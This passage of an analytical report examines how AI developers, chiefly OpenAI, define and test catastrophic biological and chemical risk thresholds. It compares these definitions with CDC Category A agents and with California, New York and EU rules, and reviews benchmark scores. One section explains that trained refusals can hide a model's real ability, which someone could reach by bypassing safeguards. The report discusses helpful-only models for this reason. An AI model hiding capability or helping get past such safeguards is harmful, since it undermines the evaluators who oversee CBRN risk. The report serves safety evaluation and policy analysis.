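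OpenAI could defend the lower rating for known agents by arguing that governments and hospitals have had decades to prepare for them. The comparison would then depend heavily on how poor the defences against a new agent would be.

A different criticism is that the bar is too high. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi saw little difference between the 2023 version's High threshold for new threats and its Critical threshold for highly dangerous ones, and guessed that a model able to help with the first kind could help a dedicated expert with the second. On that view, both abilities should be High or both Critical. Thezvi also argued that a company should stop when further development could plausibly produce a Critical model, because a company that stops only on reaching Critical has already built one.

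If thezvi is right that a model able to help with a weak new threat is practically at Critical already, the comparison with Category A can't usefully separate one model from another. OpenAI's 2025 revision would then have made things worse, since it dropped the lower step and kept the higher one. If the difference between the two steps is large, evaluators do need something like Category A to judge how dangerous a new threat must be to count as Critical. There is understandably little public evidence either way, since the most direct way to find out would be to have experts design dangerous agents. Thezvi agreed with OpenAI that a weak new threat would give warning of a catastrophic one, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much warning.

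### How dangerous Category A agents are

Three of the six diseases in Category A (anthrax, botulism and tularemia) don't normally pass from person to person. If "ease of transmission" in OpenAI's summary means transmission between people, the summary describes only the other three.

This matters because of the number of deaths OpenAI has in mind. Suppose that an attack makes 1,000 people ill with a disease that kills 30% of its victims. If the disease isn't contagious, 300 people die. If each patient infects two more on average and nobody manages to slow it down, the total number of cases after twelve further rounds of infection is

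1,000 × (2¹³ − 1) ≈ 8.2 million

and about 2.5 million people die. Without contagion, an attacker would have to make all 8.2 million people ill directly to cause the same number of deaths. The sum is crude, because people change their behaviour during an epidemic, but it shows why "millions of deaths" is a reasonable fear for a contagious agent and a much less plausible one for the others.

OpenAI may be using "transmission" loosely. The CDC's criterion for spread also covered whether an agent could reach a large population in the first place, and anthrax rated highly on that. This looser meaning fits every agent on the list, but the figure of millions then looks exaggerated for half of them.

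The narrower reading is more likely what OpenAI meant. It fits both the figure and what the company promises to do if a model reaches Critical in biology. Besides halting development, OpenAI promises to contribute to better public policy and "pandemic preparedness", and a disease can't cause a pandemic unless it spreads between people.

The CDC made its list to guide preparedness and ranked some deadlier diseases below Category A, so "comparable to a Category A agent" doesn't set a clear minimum for deadliness.

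OpenAI's explanation fits the CDC's approach better than its two-part summary does. Besides mortality and transmission, the explanation mentions disruption to public life, which is close to the CDC's criterion of public fear and disruption, and a lack of available safeguards, which is close to the need for special preparation. OpenAI may have had all four CDC criteria in mind, or it may have been describing any terrible epidemic. Either way, an evaluator who relied only on the summary in brackets would miss two of the CDC's criteria.

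The list also predates COVID-19, which killed millions of people even though it killed about 1% or less of those it infected. "High mortality" can mean that a disease kills a large share of its victims or that it kills a large number of people. The CDC rated the share, so it would have given COVID-19 its lowest rating for deaths. A new agent like COVID-19 would therefore match OpenAI's "millions of deaths" but not its "high mortality" as the CDC understood the term. It would be sensible for OpenAI to count such an agent, and it can, since Category A is only an example. But the example points evaluators towards diseases that kill a large share of patients, although a disease can kill millions without doing so.

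Category A also doesn't help with other kinds of weapon. In 2023 OpenAI used it in a table that covered all four CBRN threats, but gave no equivalent example for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2025 threshold is limited to biology and chemistry, which removes most of the mismatch. A chemical agent still can't spread from patient to patient, so no new chemical weapon would fit OpenAI's summary. OpenAI could call one Critical anyway if it were "highly dangerous", but an evaluator would have to guess how dangerous that is. The gap is tolerable if, as OpenAI believes, biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones. Perhaps a chemical weapon that could never kill millions shouldn't count as Critical, but OpenAI would do better to say so explicitly.

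### Judging an agent that nobody has made

The Category A list names only agents that were already known in 1999, so a novel agent can't literally be on it. When OpenAI refers to a "novel" Category A agent, it must mean one that would meet the criteria for the list if the CDC assessed it.

Two of the CDC's four criteria are of little use for judging an agent that doesn't exist yet. The CDC measured public fear by counting headlines, so a new agent would score zero, however frightening it turned out to be. Almost any new agent would score high on the need for special preparation, because hospitals would have no specific medicine in stock and laboratories would have no quick test for it. Neither criterion can therefore separate the worst new agents from the rest. The remaining two criteria are how ill the agent makes people and how well it spreads, which are roughly the two features in OpenAI's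 brackets. This is probably the best argument for OpenAI's short summary, though OpenAI doesn't make it.

COVID-19 illustrates how the full method would rate a new disease. On the CDC's scales in early 2020, it would have scored one plus for illness (many patients didn't need a hospital), one for deaths, three for news coverage and three for special preparation. With those eight, it would have needed only two more for spread to reach ten, the lowest total of any disease in Category A. In autumn 2019, before any news coverage, it would have needed five for spread. An evaluator considering a hypothetical agent also has no news coverage to score. By the CDC's published definition, which describes Category A agents as causing high mortality, COVID-19 might not have qualified at any time.

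Existing diseases may also be a poor guide to how bad a new one could be. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2006 report from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The report noted that evolution tends to favour diseases that don't destroy their hosts too quickly, and considered it reasonable to expect that people could engineer agents with virulence "equal to or perhaps far worse than any observed naturally". If so, Category A can serve as a minimum for Critical but is little guide to the maximum. "Comparable to" has to mean "at least as bad as", because a rule that covered an agent like smallpox but not a worse one would make no sense.

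OpenAI ran four tests on GPT-6 Astra of skills that it thinks an expert would need to design a new agent, such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra scored below the warning level on all four, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical. None of the tests estimates how deadly or contagious an agent designed with the model's help would be. This doesn't matter while models fail, because a model that lacks a necessary skill can't help design an agent of any severity. Once a model passes, OpenAI will need another way to judge whether the threats the model could help create are in the same class as those in Category A. OpenAI has said it is extending its tests to cover more routes to harm, but it has not said whether they will address severity.

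### Whether existing defences would fail

The diseases in Category A are among those the United States has prepared for most thoroughly, because officials used the list to decide where to spend money. The country has enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, and doctors can treat anthrax, plague and tularemia with antibiotics. So OpenAI's warning of "few available societal safeguards" has to rest on the word "novel", since the comparison with Category A doesn't support it.

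With that word included, the comparison works rather well. The CDC rated deaths by how many patients would die without treatment. That number is the relevant one for a new disease with no treatment, but it is somewhat artificial for plague, because most plague patients who get antibiotics in time survive. A new agent with the same ratings as plague could therefore be a good deal worse in practice.

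The weak point is the assumption that a new agent would escape existing defences. It might be so similar to a known agent that the same drugs or vaccines would work against it. OpenAI can make the assumption true by definition if it counts an agent as novel only when existing defences mostly fail against it. But it would then have to show that they mostly fail before rating a model Critical, which is hard to do for an agent that nobody has made. If an agent only has to differ from known ones to count as novel, the rating is easier to apply, but it will cover some agents that existing defences work against.

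Some defences also don't depend on knowing the agent in advance. Masks, ventilation and isolating patients work to some extent against many diseases that spread through the air. Scientists can also develop vaccines faster than they once could. The first COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year of the virus being identified, though well over a million people had died by then. OpenAI's word "few" allows for partial defences like these.

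The premise could become less true over time, and OpenAI is trying to make it so. In May 2026 it announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme to help trusted developers build tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. The following month, it argued in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* that societies will need such tools to strengthen their defences faster than the risks grow. If this effort succeeds, an agent that would have caused a catastrophe in 2023 might cause only a serious outbreak in 2030, and OpenAI could reasonably raise the bar for Critical. But it would be judging defences it had helped to build, when a lower bar would stop it from developing its own model.

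### What others use instead

OpenAI may be the only developer that uses Category A in this way. When Pannu and colleagues surveyed twelve developers in March 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specific thresholds for biological risk, and Anthropic's was a set of test scores. The definitions that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have published since then rely on expected harm, the kind of help a model gives, or how often it refuses. Governments have taken other approaches too. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, referred to models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Newer laws tend to use numbers of deaths.

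Pannu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, propose pandemic potential as the criterion. They want evaluators to concentrate on abilities that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of something new that causes a pandemic in people, or a similar disaster among animals or plants or in the environment. They chose pandemics because there may be little chance of stopping one after it starts. An accident by well-meaning researchers counts as much as a deliberate attack. They argue that testing for every possible misuse of biology would be impossible and would hold back too much research.

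Pannu and colleagues oppose building these tests around lists of pathogens. A list gives people a clear rule, and they accept that lists are still useful for controlling access to whole organisms, for example through export controls. But scientists increasingly work with parts of organisms and can transfer traits between them, so an organism's name is a weaker guide to the danger than it used to be. A list can also create false confidence about anything that isn't on it. American policy on risky laboratory research had moved in the same direction, with rules published in May 2024 that gave the highest priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic, whichever pathogen the scientists started with.

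Most of this criticism doesn't apply to OpenAI, which uses the list to indicate how severe a threat must be, not to decide which agents to test for. Pannu and colleagues seem to agree. They quote the Critical threshold twice and approve of it as a step towards testing for abilities. Both times they leave out the words about Category A, and the threshold still makes sense without them.

Pandemic potential also has weaknesses as a criterion. It would exclude a new agent similar to anthrax, which might kill thousands of people without spreading from person to person. It could also include a new disease as mild as a cold unless evaluators added a severity requirement, and Pannu and colleagues do limit their proposal to large-scale harm. They admit that it is difficult to quantify how much a model must speed up the work to reach the threshold.

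Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, requires potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. This avoids the confusion over "high mortality", since COVID-19 did its damage by infecting so many people. Readers also have a much better idea of what COVID-19 was like than of why the CDC put tularemia on its Category A list in 1999. The comparison is still loose, because Anthropic doesn't specify which death toll it means or how to weigh deaths against economic damage. The official count is about 7 million deaths, while the World Health Organization estimated that there were nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone.

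A developer could also define the threshold as a number of deaths, which would work for every kind of weapon. But that number depends on the response to an attack as well as on the agent. In the example of the contagious disease, about 2.5 million people died after twelve rounds of infection. If health authorities had stopped it after eight, the same agent would have killed about 150,000. Two evaluators who agreed about everything a model could do might still disagree about the number of deaths by a factor of 16 or more. Mortality and transmissibility are also hard to predict for a new agent, but they depend less on what governments do.

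These yardsticks give different answers for four invented cases. The third column takes "high mortality" to mean the share of patients who die.

| New agent | Resembles at least one Category A agent | High mortality and easy transmission between people | Could cause a pandemic | Damage like that of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills a third of patients and spreads easily between people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
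| Kills a third of patients but doesn't spread between people | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| Kills one patient in 200 and spreads around the world | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new chemical poison | No | No | No | Unlikely |

Every standard includes the first case, which is probably the one OpenAI had in mind, but the standards differ on the second and third. An evaluator who took the comparison with Category A literally would worry about the non-contagious disease and might overlook the one that spreads around the world, which is far more likely to kill millions.

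Category A has some advantages for OpenAI. Biosecurity specialists recognise the name, and citing it reveals nothing to an attacker because the list has been public for 25 years. But a threshold that referred to a new agent able to spread easily between people and kill millions would be just as safe to publish, and specialists would understand it at least as well. OpenAI's own explanation already contains most of this wording. The threshold would also include the disease that kills one patient in 200.

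OpenAI could move those words into the threshold in its planned rewrite of the framework, much of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wants the new version to "better reflect the capabilities of future models", but it hasn't announced whether the biological thresholds will change.

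## How much harm the thresholds are meant to prevent

The comparison with Category A applies only to new weapons at OpenAI's upper threshold. OpenAI and the governments that regulate it also set more general thresholds for how much harm a risk must involve before it counts. OpenAI's policy covers risks of thousands of deaths, while the laws of California and New York start at just over 50.

### Two figures in one company

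OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is at least 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money.

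The lower figure comes from the law. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the safety framework that California requires it to publish and as the public summary that the European Union's code of practice calls for. The company says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it sets out OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law.

It is reasonable, up to a point, for the state laws to cover smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, because they require less of companies. The Framework can delay a launch or halt development, whereas the laws mostly require companies to assess risks and publish what they do about them.

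But the two documents define the lower threshold in the same words, without a minimum number of deaths. If readers take the minimum from the rest of each document, it is thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the Preparedness Framework and just over 50 deaths in the newer document. A model that could help novices kill a few hundred people with a chemical weapon, but no more, would then be in Tier 2 under the newer document but arguably not High under the Preparedness Framework.

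### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

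This condition depends on how good the help is, whereas company thresholds depend mostly on who receives it. A model that gave expert-level help to specialists working on a known weapon could pose a catastrophic risk under the act, even if it did not help novices and OpenAI left it in Tier 1. The act also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, for which OpenAI has set no threshold.

California also chose its own baseline, which excludes risks from information that anyone can find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A company can therefore cite a textbook or a website to show that information is already available, but not a rival's downloadable model. The baseline is the present internet without AI, so one reckless release can't make every later model look harmless. The rule is less clear when a website publishes text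 that a model wrote, or when a model combines scattered public facts into an answer that exists nowhere else.

The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must:

- publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies protections
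- comply with that framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

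The state leaves companies to set their own thresholds. Its main contribution is to require them by law to follow their policies, which they could previously ignore. But OpenAI chose the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the act. The instruction to halt development at Critical is in the older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI did not repeat it for Tier 3 in the newer document. California would probably struggle to penalise OpenAI just for disregarding that instruction, though the act separately forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

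New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, including the CBRN condition and the exception for public information. The act is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, and report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which can write further rules.

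New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity might well hurt more than the fine.

Both states had considered a higher figure. A 2025 draft of California's bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that New York's first version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The change matters little for a contagious disease, which could easily pass either figure, but more for chemical attacks, whose harm usually stays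 local.

No federal legislation of this kind existed when New York's governor signed the final text, and Cooley described the American approach as "state-led". Federal rules could still replace part of the state ones, because both states allow their officials to accept compliance with a federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least substantially equivalent to their own. The federal executive has also opposed state regulation, and Mondaq notes that President Trump suggested several ways to attack laws like New York's in an executive order.

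### The European Union

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Under the timetable in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), from Portugal's trade agency AICEP, the underlying rules became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for older ones in August 2027.

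The code's CBRN provision covers risks from enabling attacks "or accidents". This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could have, at any stage from design to use. The provision gives no number of deaths. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this European description almost word for word and adds a Californian figure for the size of the harm.

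Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for CBRN based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The *Frontier Governance Framework* stops at Tier 3, so if a model reached Tier 3 for CBRN, OpenAI would have to write a Tier 4. OpenAI may already need a Tier 4 for cyberattacks, because Astra met the Critical threshold there, which has practically the same definition as Tier 3.

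Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, allow a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. These requirements go much further than the American laws, which rely on companies to set their own conditions for release.

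The word "acceptable" is the weak point because, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, developers choose the level of risk they will accept. They must choose it in advance so that they can't adjust it just before a launch, but they can revise their frameworks later. They must explain each change and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, so the regulator would at least see a revision made for the developer's convenience.

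| Document | Scale of harm | CBRN condition | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Help with, or automated production of, biological or chemical threats | Have protections in place before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| California's act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing any CBRN weapon | Publish and follow a framework with thresholds; report incidents within 15 days |
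| New York's act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement |
| EU code | No figure | Lower barriers to, or greater impact from, CBRN attacks or accidents | Define measurable tiers; proceed only if the risk is acceptable |

### An incident with 60 deaths

Suppose someone uses expert-level help from a frontier model, which they couldn't have found in public sources, to make a chemical weapon and kill 60 people in one attack. The death toll would pass the figure of 50 in California and New York but fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since 60 is only 3% of 2,000.

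The developer would have to report the attack whether or not it was severe by OpenAI's standard. California would require a report within 15 days and, from 2027, New York would require one within 72 hours. The EU code would require one within 10 days of the developer learning that its model was involved, even if only one person had died.

If the attack instead killed 30 people and seriously injured another 30, it would still exceed California's threshold, which counts both groups. It wouldn't exceed the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, because OpenAI left out injuries when it restated the law. The omission probably has no legal effect, since OpenAI writes elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, but an employee who used only OpenAI's threshold could miss a reportable incident.

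If the same person instead carried out two separate attacks that killed 40 people each, neither would pass the state figure, even though 80 people would have died. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Read literally, it would count fifty attacks that killed 60 people each as severe harm, because 3,000 people would have died in total. OpenAI's definition is broader than the states' in this one respect, which fits the company's concern that novices with a capable model would attack more often.

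A developer has to judge how likely an attack is before one has happened. The state laws require the risk to be "foreseeable and material". They don't set a cutoff between a one in ten chance of 60 deaths next year, which is surely material, and a one in a billion chance, which surely isn't.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. The distinction comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which looks at how other industries decide what is safe enough. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year for each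 plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A model can stay on the same side of a capability threshold while the risk from it changes a great deal. Suppose that 20 people a year would try to use a model for an attack that kills more than 50 people, and that unrestricted access would raise each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If safeguards stop a fraction *s* of them from getting this help, the expected number of extra attacks a year is

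20 × 0.001 × (1 − *s*)

Without safeguards, this is 0.02 extra attacks a year, or one every 50 years. Suppose the limit is one every 10,000 years. For the same model, safeguards that stop 99% of these people reduce the risk to one attack every 5,000 years, which is still too high, while safeguards that stop 99.9% reduce it to one every 50,000 years, which is well within the limit.

The example also shows why risk thresholds are hard to use. If 200 people would try instead of 20, the risk with the better safeguards is one in 5,000 years and the model fails. Nobody knows how many people would try, and a company that wanted to launch could choose the lower number. Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Setting the limit also requires a non-technical judgment about how to weigh possible deaths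 against the benefits of a general-purpose technology.

They still see good reasons to set a limit on risk. A company that fixes an acceptable level of risk beforehand can't so easily persuade itself that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Using the same limit across areas such as biology and cyberattacks would also help it divide its safety spending sensibly between them. And a limit on risk lets the company replace a protection with a better one, while a rule that ties a capability to particular protections may lock in measures that turn out to be poor.

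The case for capability thresholds is mostly practical, since testers can examine a model before release but can't observe its future misuse. A capability is only a proxy for risk, though. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares AI companies' threshold definitions, finds that Anthropic doesn't seem to take the wording of its thresholds literally and treats it as a poor proxy for the underlying danger.

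Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. In the example, with 20 people trying and safeguards that stop 99% of them, the risk reaches the limit when the model adds 0.05 percentage points to each person's chance of success, so that increase would be the capability threshold. No ordinary trial could detect so small a difference, so the company would still have to translate it into a description of what the model can do, with the aim of keeping risk within the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reached a similar view after consulting experts from government, industry and universities. It favours numerical risk tiers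 because they clarify how a capability relates to expected harm, with systematic qualitative analysis where numerical estimates are inadequate.

Most companies have done only part of this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because its capability thresholds had no probabilities attached. Under its newer document, OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of CBRN harm, as the EU code requires, but publishes no limit for either. The code accepts terms such as "unlikely" and "high impact", so OpenAI doesn't have to use numbers.

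Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set such limits, because the public bears the risk. California and New York have set a figure for the harm but describe its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". The EU requires developers to consider both harm and likelihood, but lets them decide how much risk is too much.

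## Tests of the model alone, and the scores that count as a warning

To apply a capability threshold, a developer has to find out what its model can do. No developer will check directly whether a model helps somebody make a weapon, so each one tests skills that such a person would probably need. Many of the published results come from exams and computing tasks that the model does by itself. These are easy enough to repeat with every new model, but a good score is evidence that the model could help somebody make a weapon only if the developer has picked the right skills.

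OpenAI explains its choices in the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. For High, the lower threshold, it assumes that one of the main obstacles for people with basic training is practical laboratory knowledge. This includes "tacit" knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work, and troubleshooting (figuring out why an experiment failed). Four tests cover those skills. For Critical, the upper threshold, OpenAI assumes that the obstacles include having original ideas and designing new pathogens. Another four tests cover design.

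### From a skill to a warning score

For TroubleshootingBench, one of the tests for High, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in relevant subjects to write out laboratory procedures they had used. Anyone who started from a publication had to change several steps significantly. The scientists then wrote 156 questions, three about each of 52 procedures. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong and how to fix it. Independent experts reviewed the questions. The procedures are not available online, so a model can't have memorised them in training, which would contaminate the test.

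OpenAI then gave the test to 12 other experts with PhDs and set its indicative threshold, the score that counts as a warning, at their 80th-percentile score of 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%, above the threshold and higher than most of the experts.

A panel of 12 is small for this purpose because the 80th percentile depends on its best two or three members. If OpenAI drew the panel at random from all such experts, each member had a one in five chance of belonging to the top fifth of the profession. There is about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that none of the 12 did, which would make the warning score too low, and about a 7% chance that five or more did, which would make it too high. This matters less for Astra, with its lead of 12 points, than it would for a model that scored 38%.

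The choice of the 80th percentile raises a bigger question, because the High threshold concerns help for people with basic training, and a model as good as an average expert could presumably help them a great deal. On OpenAI's virology test, the average expert scored 22.1% and the warning score is 31%, so a model that scored 27% would outscore the average expert without setting off the warning.

There is also a reason to set the warning score high. In a written test, an expert has already noticed that something failed and described it clearly. A novice may not notice the failure, or may leave out a crucial detail, so the model would be less useful to them than its score suggests. The two errors have opposite effects, and a test of the model alone can't show which is larger, but trials with people, covered in the next section, can.

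Astra scored below the warning score on only one test for High, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which has 108 questions adapted from a set by the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI tested 19 PhD scientists on it and set the warning score at their 80th percentile, 54%. Astra got 41.36%. This seems odd at first, because ProtocolQA, unlike TroubleshootingBench, uses published procedures, which the model may well have read.

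Much of the difference comes from the experts' scores. Their 80th-percentile score was almost 18 points higher on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, while Astra's score was 7 points lower. A model can therefore pass one test and fail another with fairly similar scores, because the experts found one much easier.

The fourth test has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its warning score, 80%, is what a panel of experts would get by answering each question with its members' most common choice. This is a stricter standard than a typical expert's score because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If five experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority will be right on about 84% of questions.

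### When refusals hide ability

Astra's first score on the 60 questions was 63.33%, well under the mark. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse or only partly answer some questions that could help an attacker, and Astra did this very often on this test. A refusal shows that the training worked, but the model may still be able to answer, and somebody might get that answer by bypassing the safeguards.

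OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, as a cautious upper limit. An evaluator could instead leave out the refused questions. The last column below shows the score calculated that way from OpenAI's two figures.

| Test | Warning score | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60% |
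| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57% |

How refusals are scored changes the outcome only on the test of tacit knowledge. Astra's scores on that test correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. To reach the mark of 48, it would have had to answer at least 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. It got 38 of the other 44 right, so it would probably have reached the mark unless the questions it refused were mainly the hardest ones.

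Refusals also make models difficult to compare. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and some of its adjusted scores jumped. OpenAI attributes most of the jump to safety training rather than new ability. The unadjusted scores can mislead in the other direction. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) covers a model for approved life scientists, which the company trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. That model scored 53.31% on TroubleshootingBench, five points above Astra's unadjusted score three months later, but the gap does not show that Astra knew less.

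The cleaner solution is to test a helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse. OpenAI reports results from such a model for its Critical tests but relies on the adjustment for its High tests. Outside testers sometimes call these models "railfree".

Even a model that answers every question may score below its full ability. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer attempts might raise the scores. The June figures give some idea of the effect of longer attempts, because they include GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 49.58% on TroubleshootingBench, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5, and the two scored almost the same on ProtocolQA.

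On the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% (47 right) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% (49 right). The warning score is 48, so one model fell a question below it and the other landed a question above. Such narrow differences are possible wherever the warning score is set, which is a good reason to use several tests and to avoid treating any single score as a border between safe and dangerous.

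### The Virology Capabilities Test and outside testers

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and tests several developers' models. OpenAI uses 322 of them. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model has to select every true statement and no false ones.

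This all-or-nothing rule explains why experts score so low. On a question with six statements, a person who judges each one correctly 78% of the time will get all six right only about 22% of the time (0.78⁶), which is the average expert's score. The newest models score about 61%, which under the same assumptions corresponds to 92% per statement. The models are clearly ahead, but comparing 92% with 78% gives a fairer idea of the difference in knowledge than comparing 61% with 22%. The rule also makes lucky guesses rare, since even a question with four statements has 16 possible combinations of answers.

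The warning score is based on the results of 36 experts. Their 78th percentile score was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78% when OpenAI ran the test. SecureBio, which excludes refusals, measured Astra's score at 57.8%, and at 57.7% on a revised version of the test called VCT-v2.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) has the latest figures. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. Four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 59% and 62%, at the top of SecureBio's chart with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The expert baseline on that chart is 21.6%, slightly lower than the figure OpenAI quotes.

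SecureBio designed VCT-v2 to resist shortcuts, such as guessing the answer from how a question is worded. Models scored about the same on it as on the earlier version, which suggests they had not been relying heavily on such shortcuts.

An outside test can also compare models from different companies. SecureBio can score every model it tests on the same scale. OpenAI's unpublished questions can show that one OpenAI model is better than another, but nobody else can test Claude on them without OpenAI's permission.

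Scores on SecureBio's other benchmarks have not risen with every new model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on the OpenAI flagship of June 2026, found that the model beat every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. One of them, World-Class Bio, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points above GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 61.6%, and SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse on this test while improving slightly on another about human pathogens. SecureBio found "mixed changes" and no distinct step up in biological capability.

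World-Class Bio is the benchmark closest to Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Replacing a specialist takes more than matching their knowledge. SecureBio's biologists worked with GPT-5.6 Sol on sensitive topics and judged that it gave experts meaningful uplift, but that people still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective.

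SecureBio also sets longer tasks in which a model has to plan, write code and use scientific software. In one, it has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. SecureBio had earlier reported an average of 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark, presumably with different tasks or a different version of the model. Small differences on a benchmark like this don't mean much, because the two averages for GPT-5.6 Sol were almost as far apart as the averages for the two different models.

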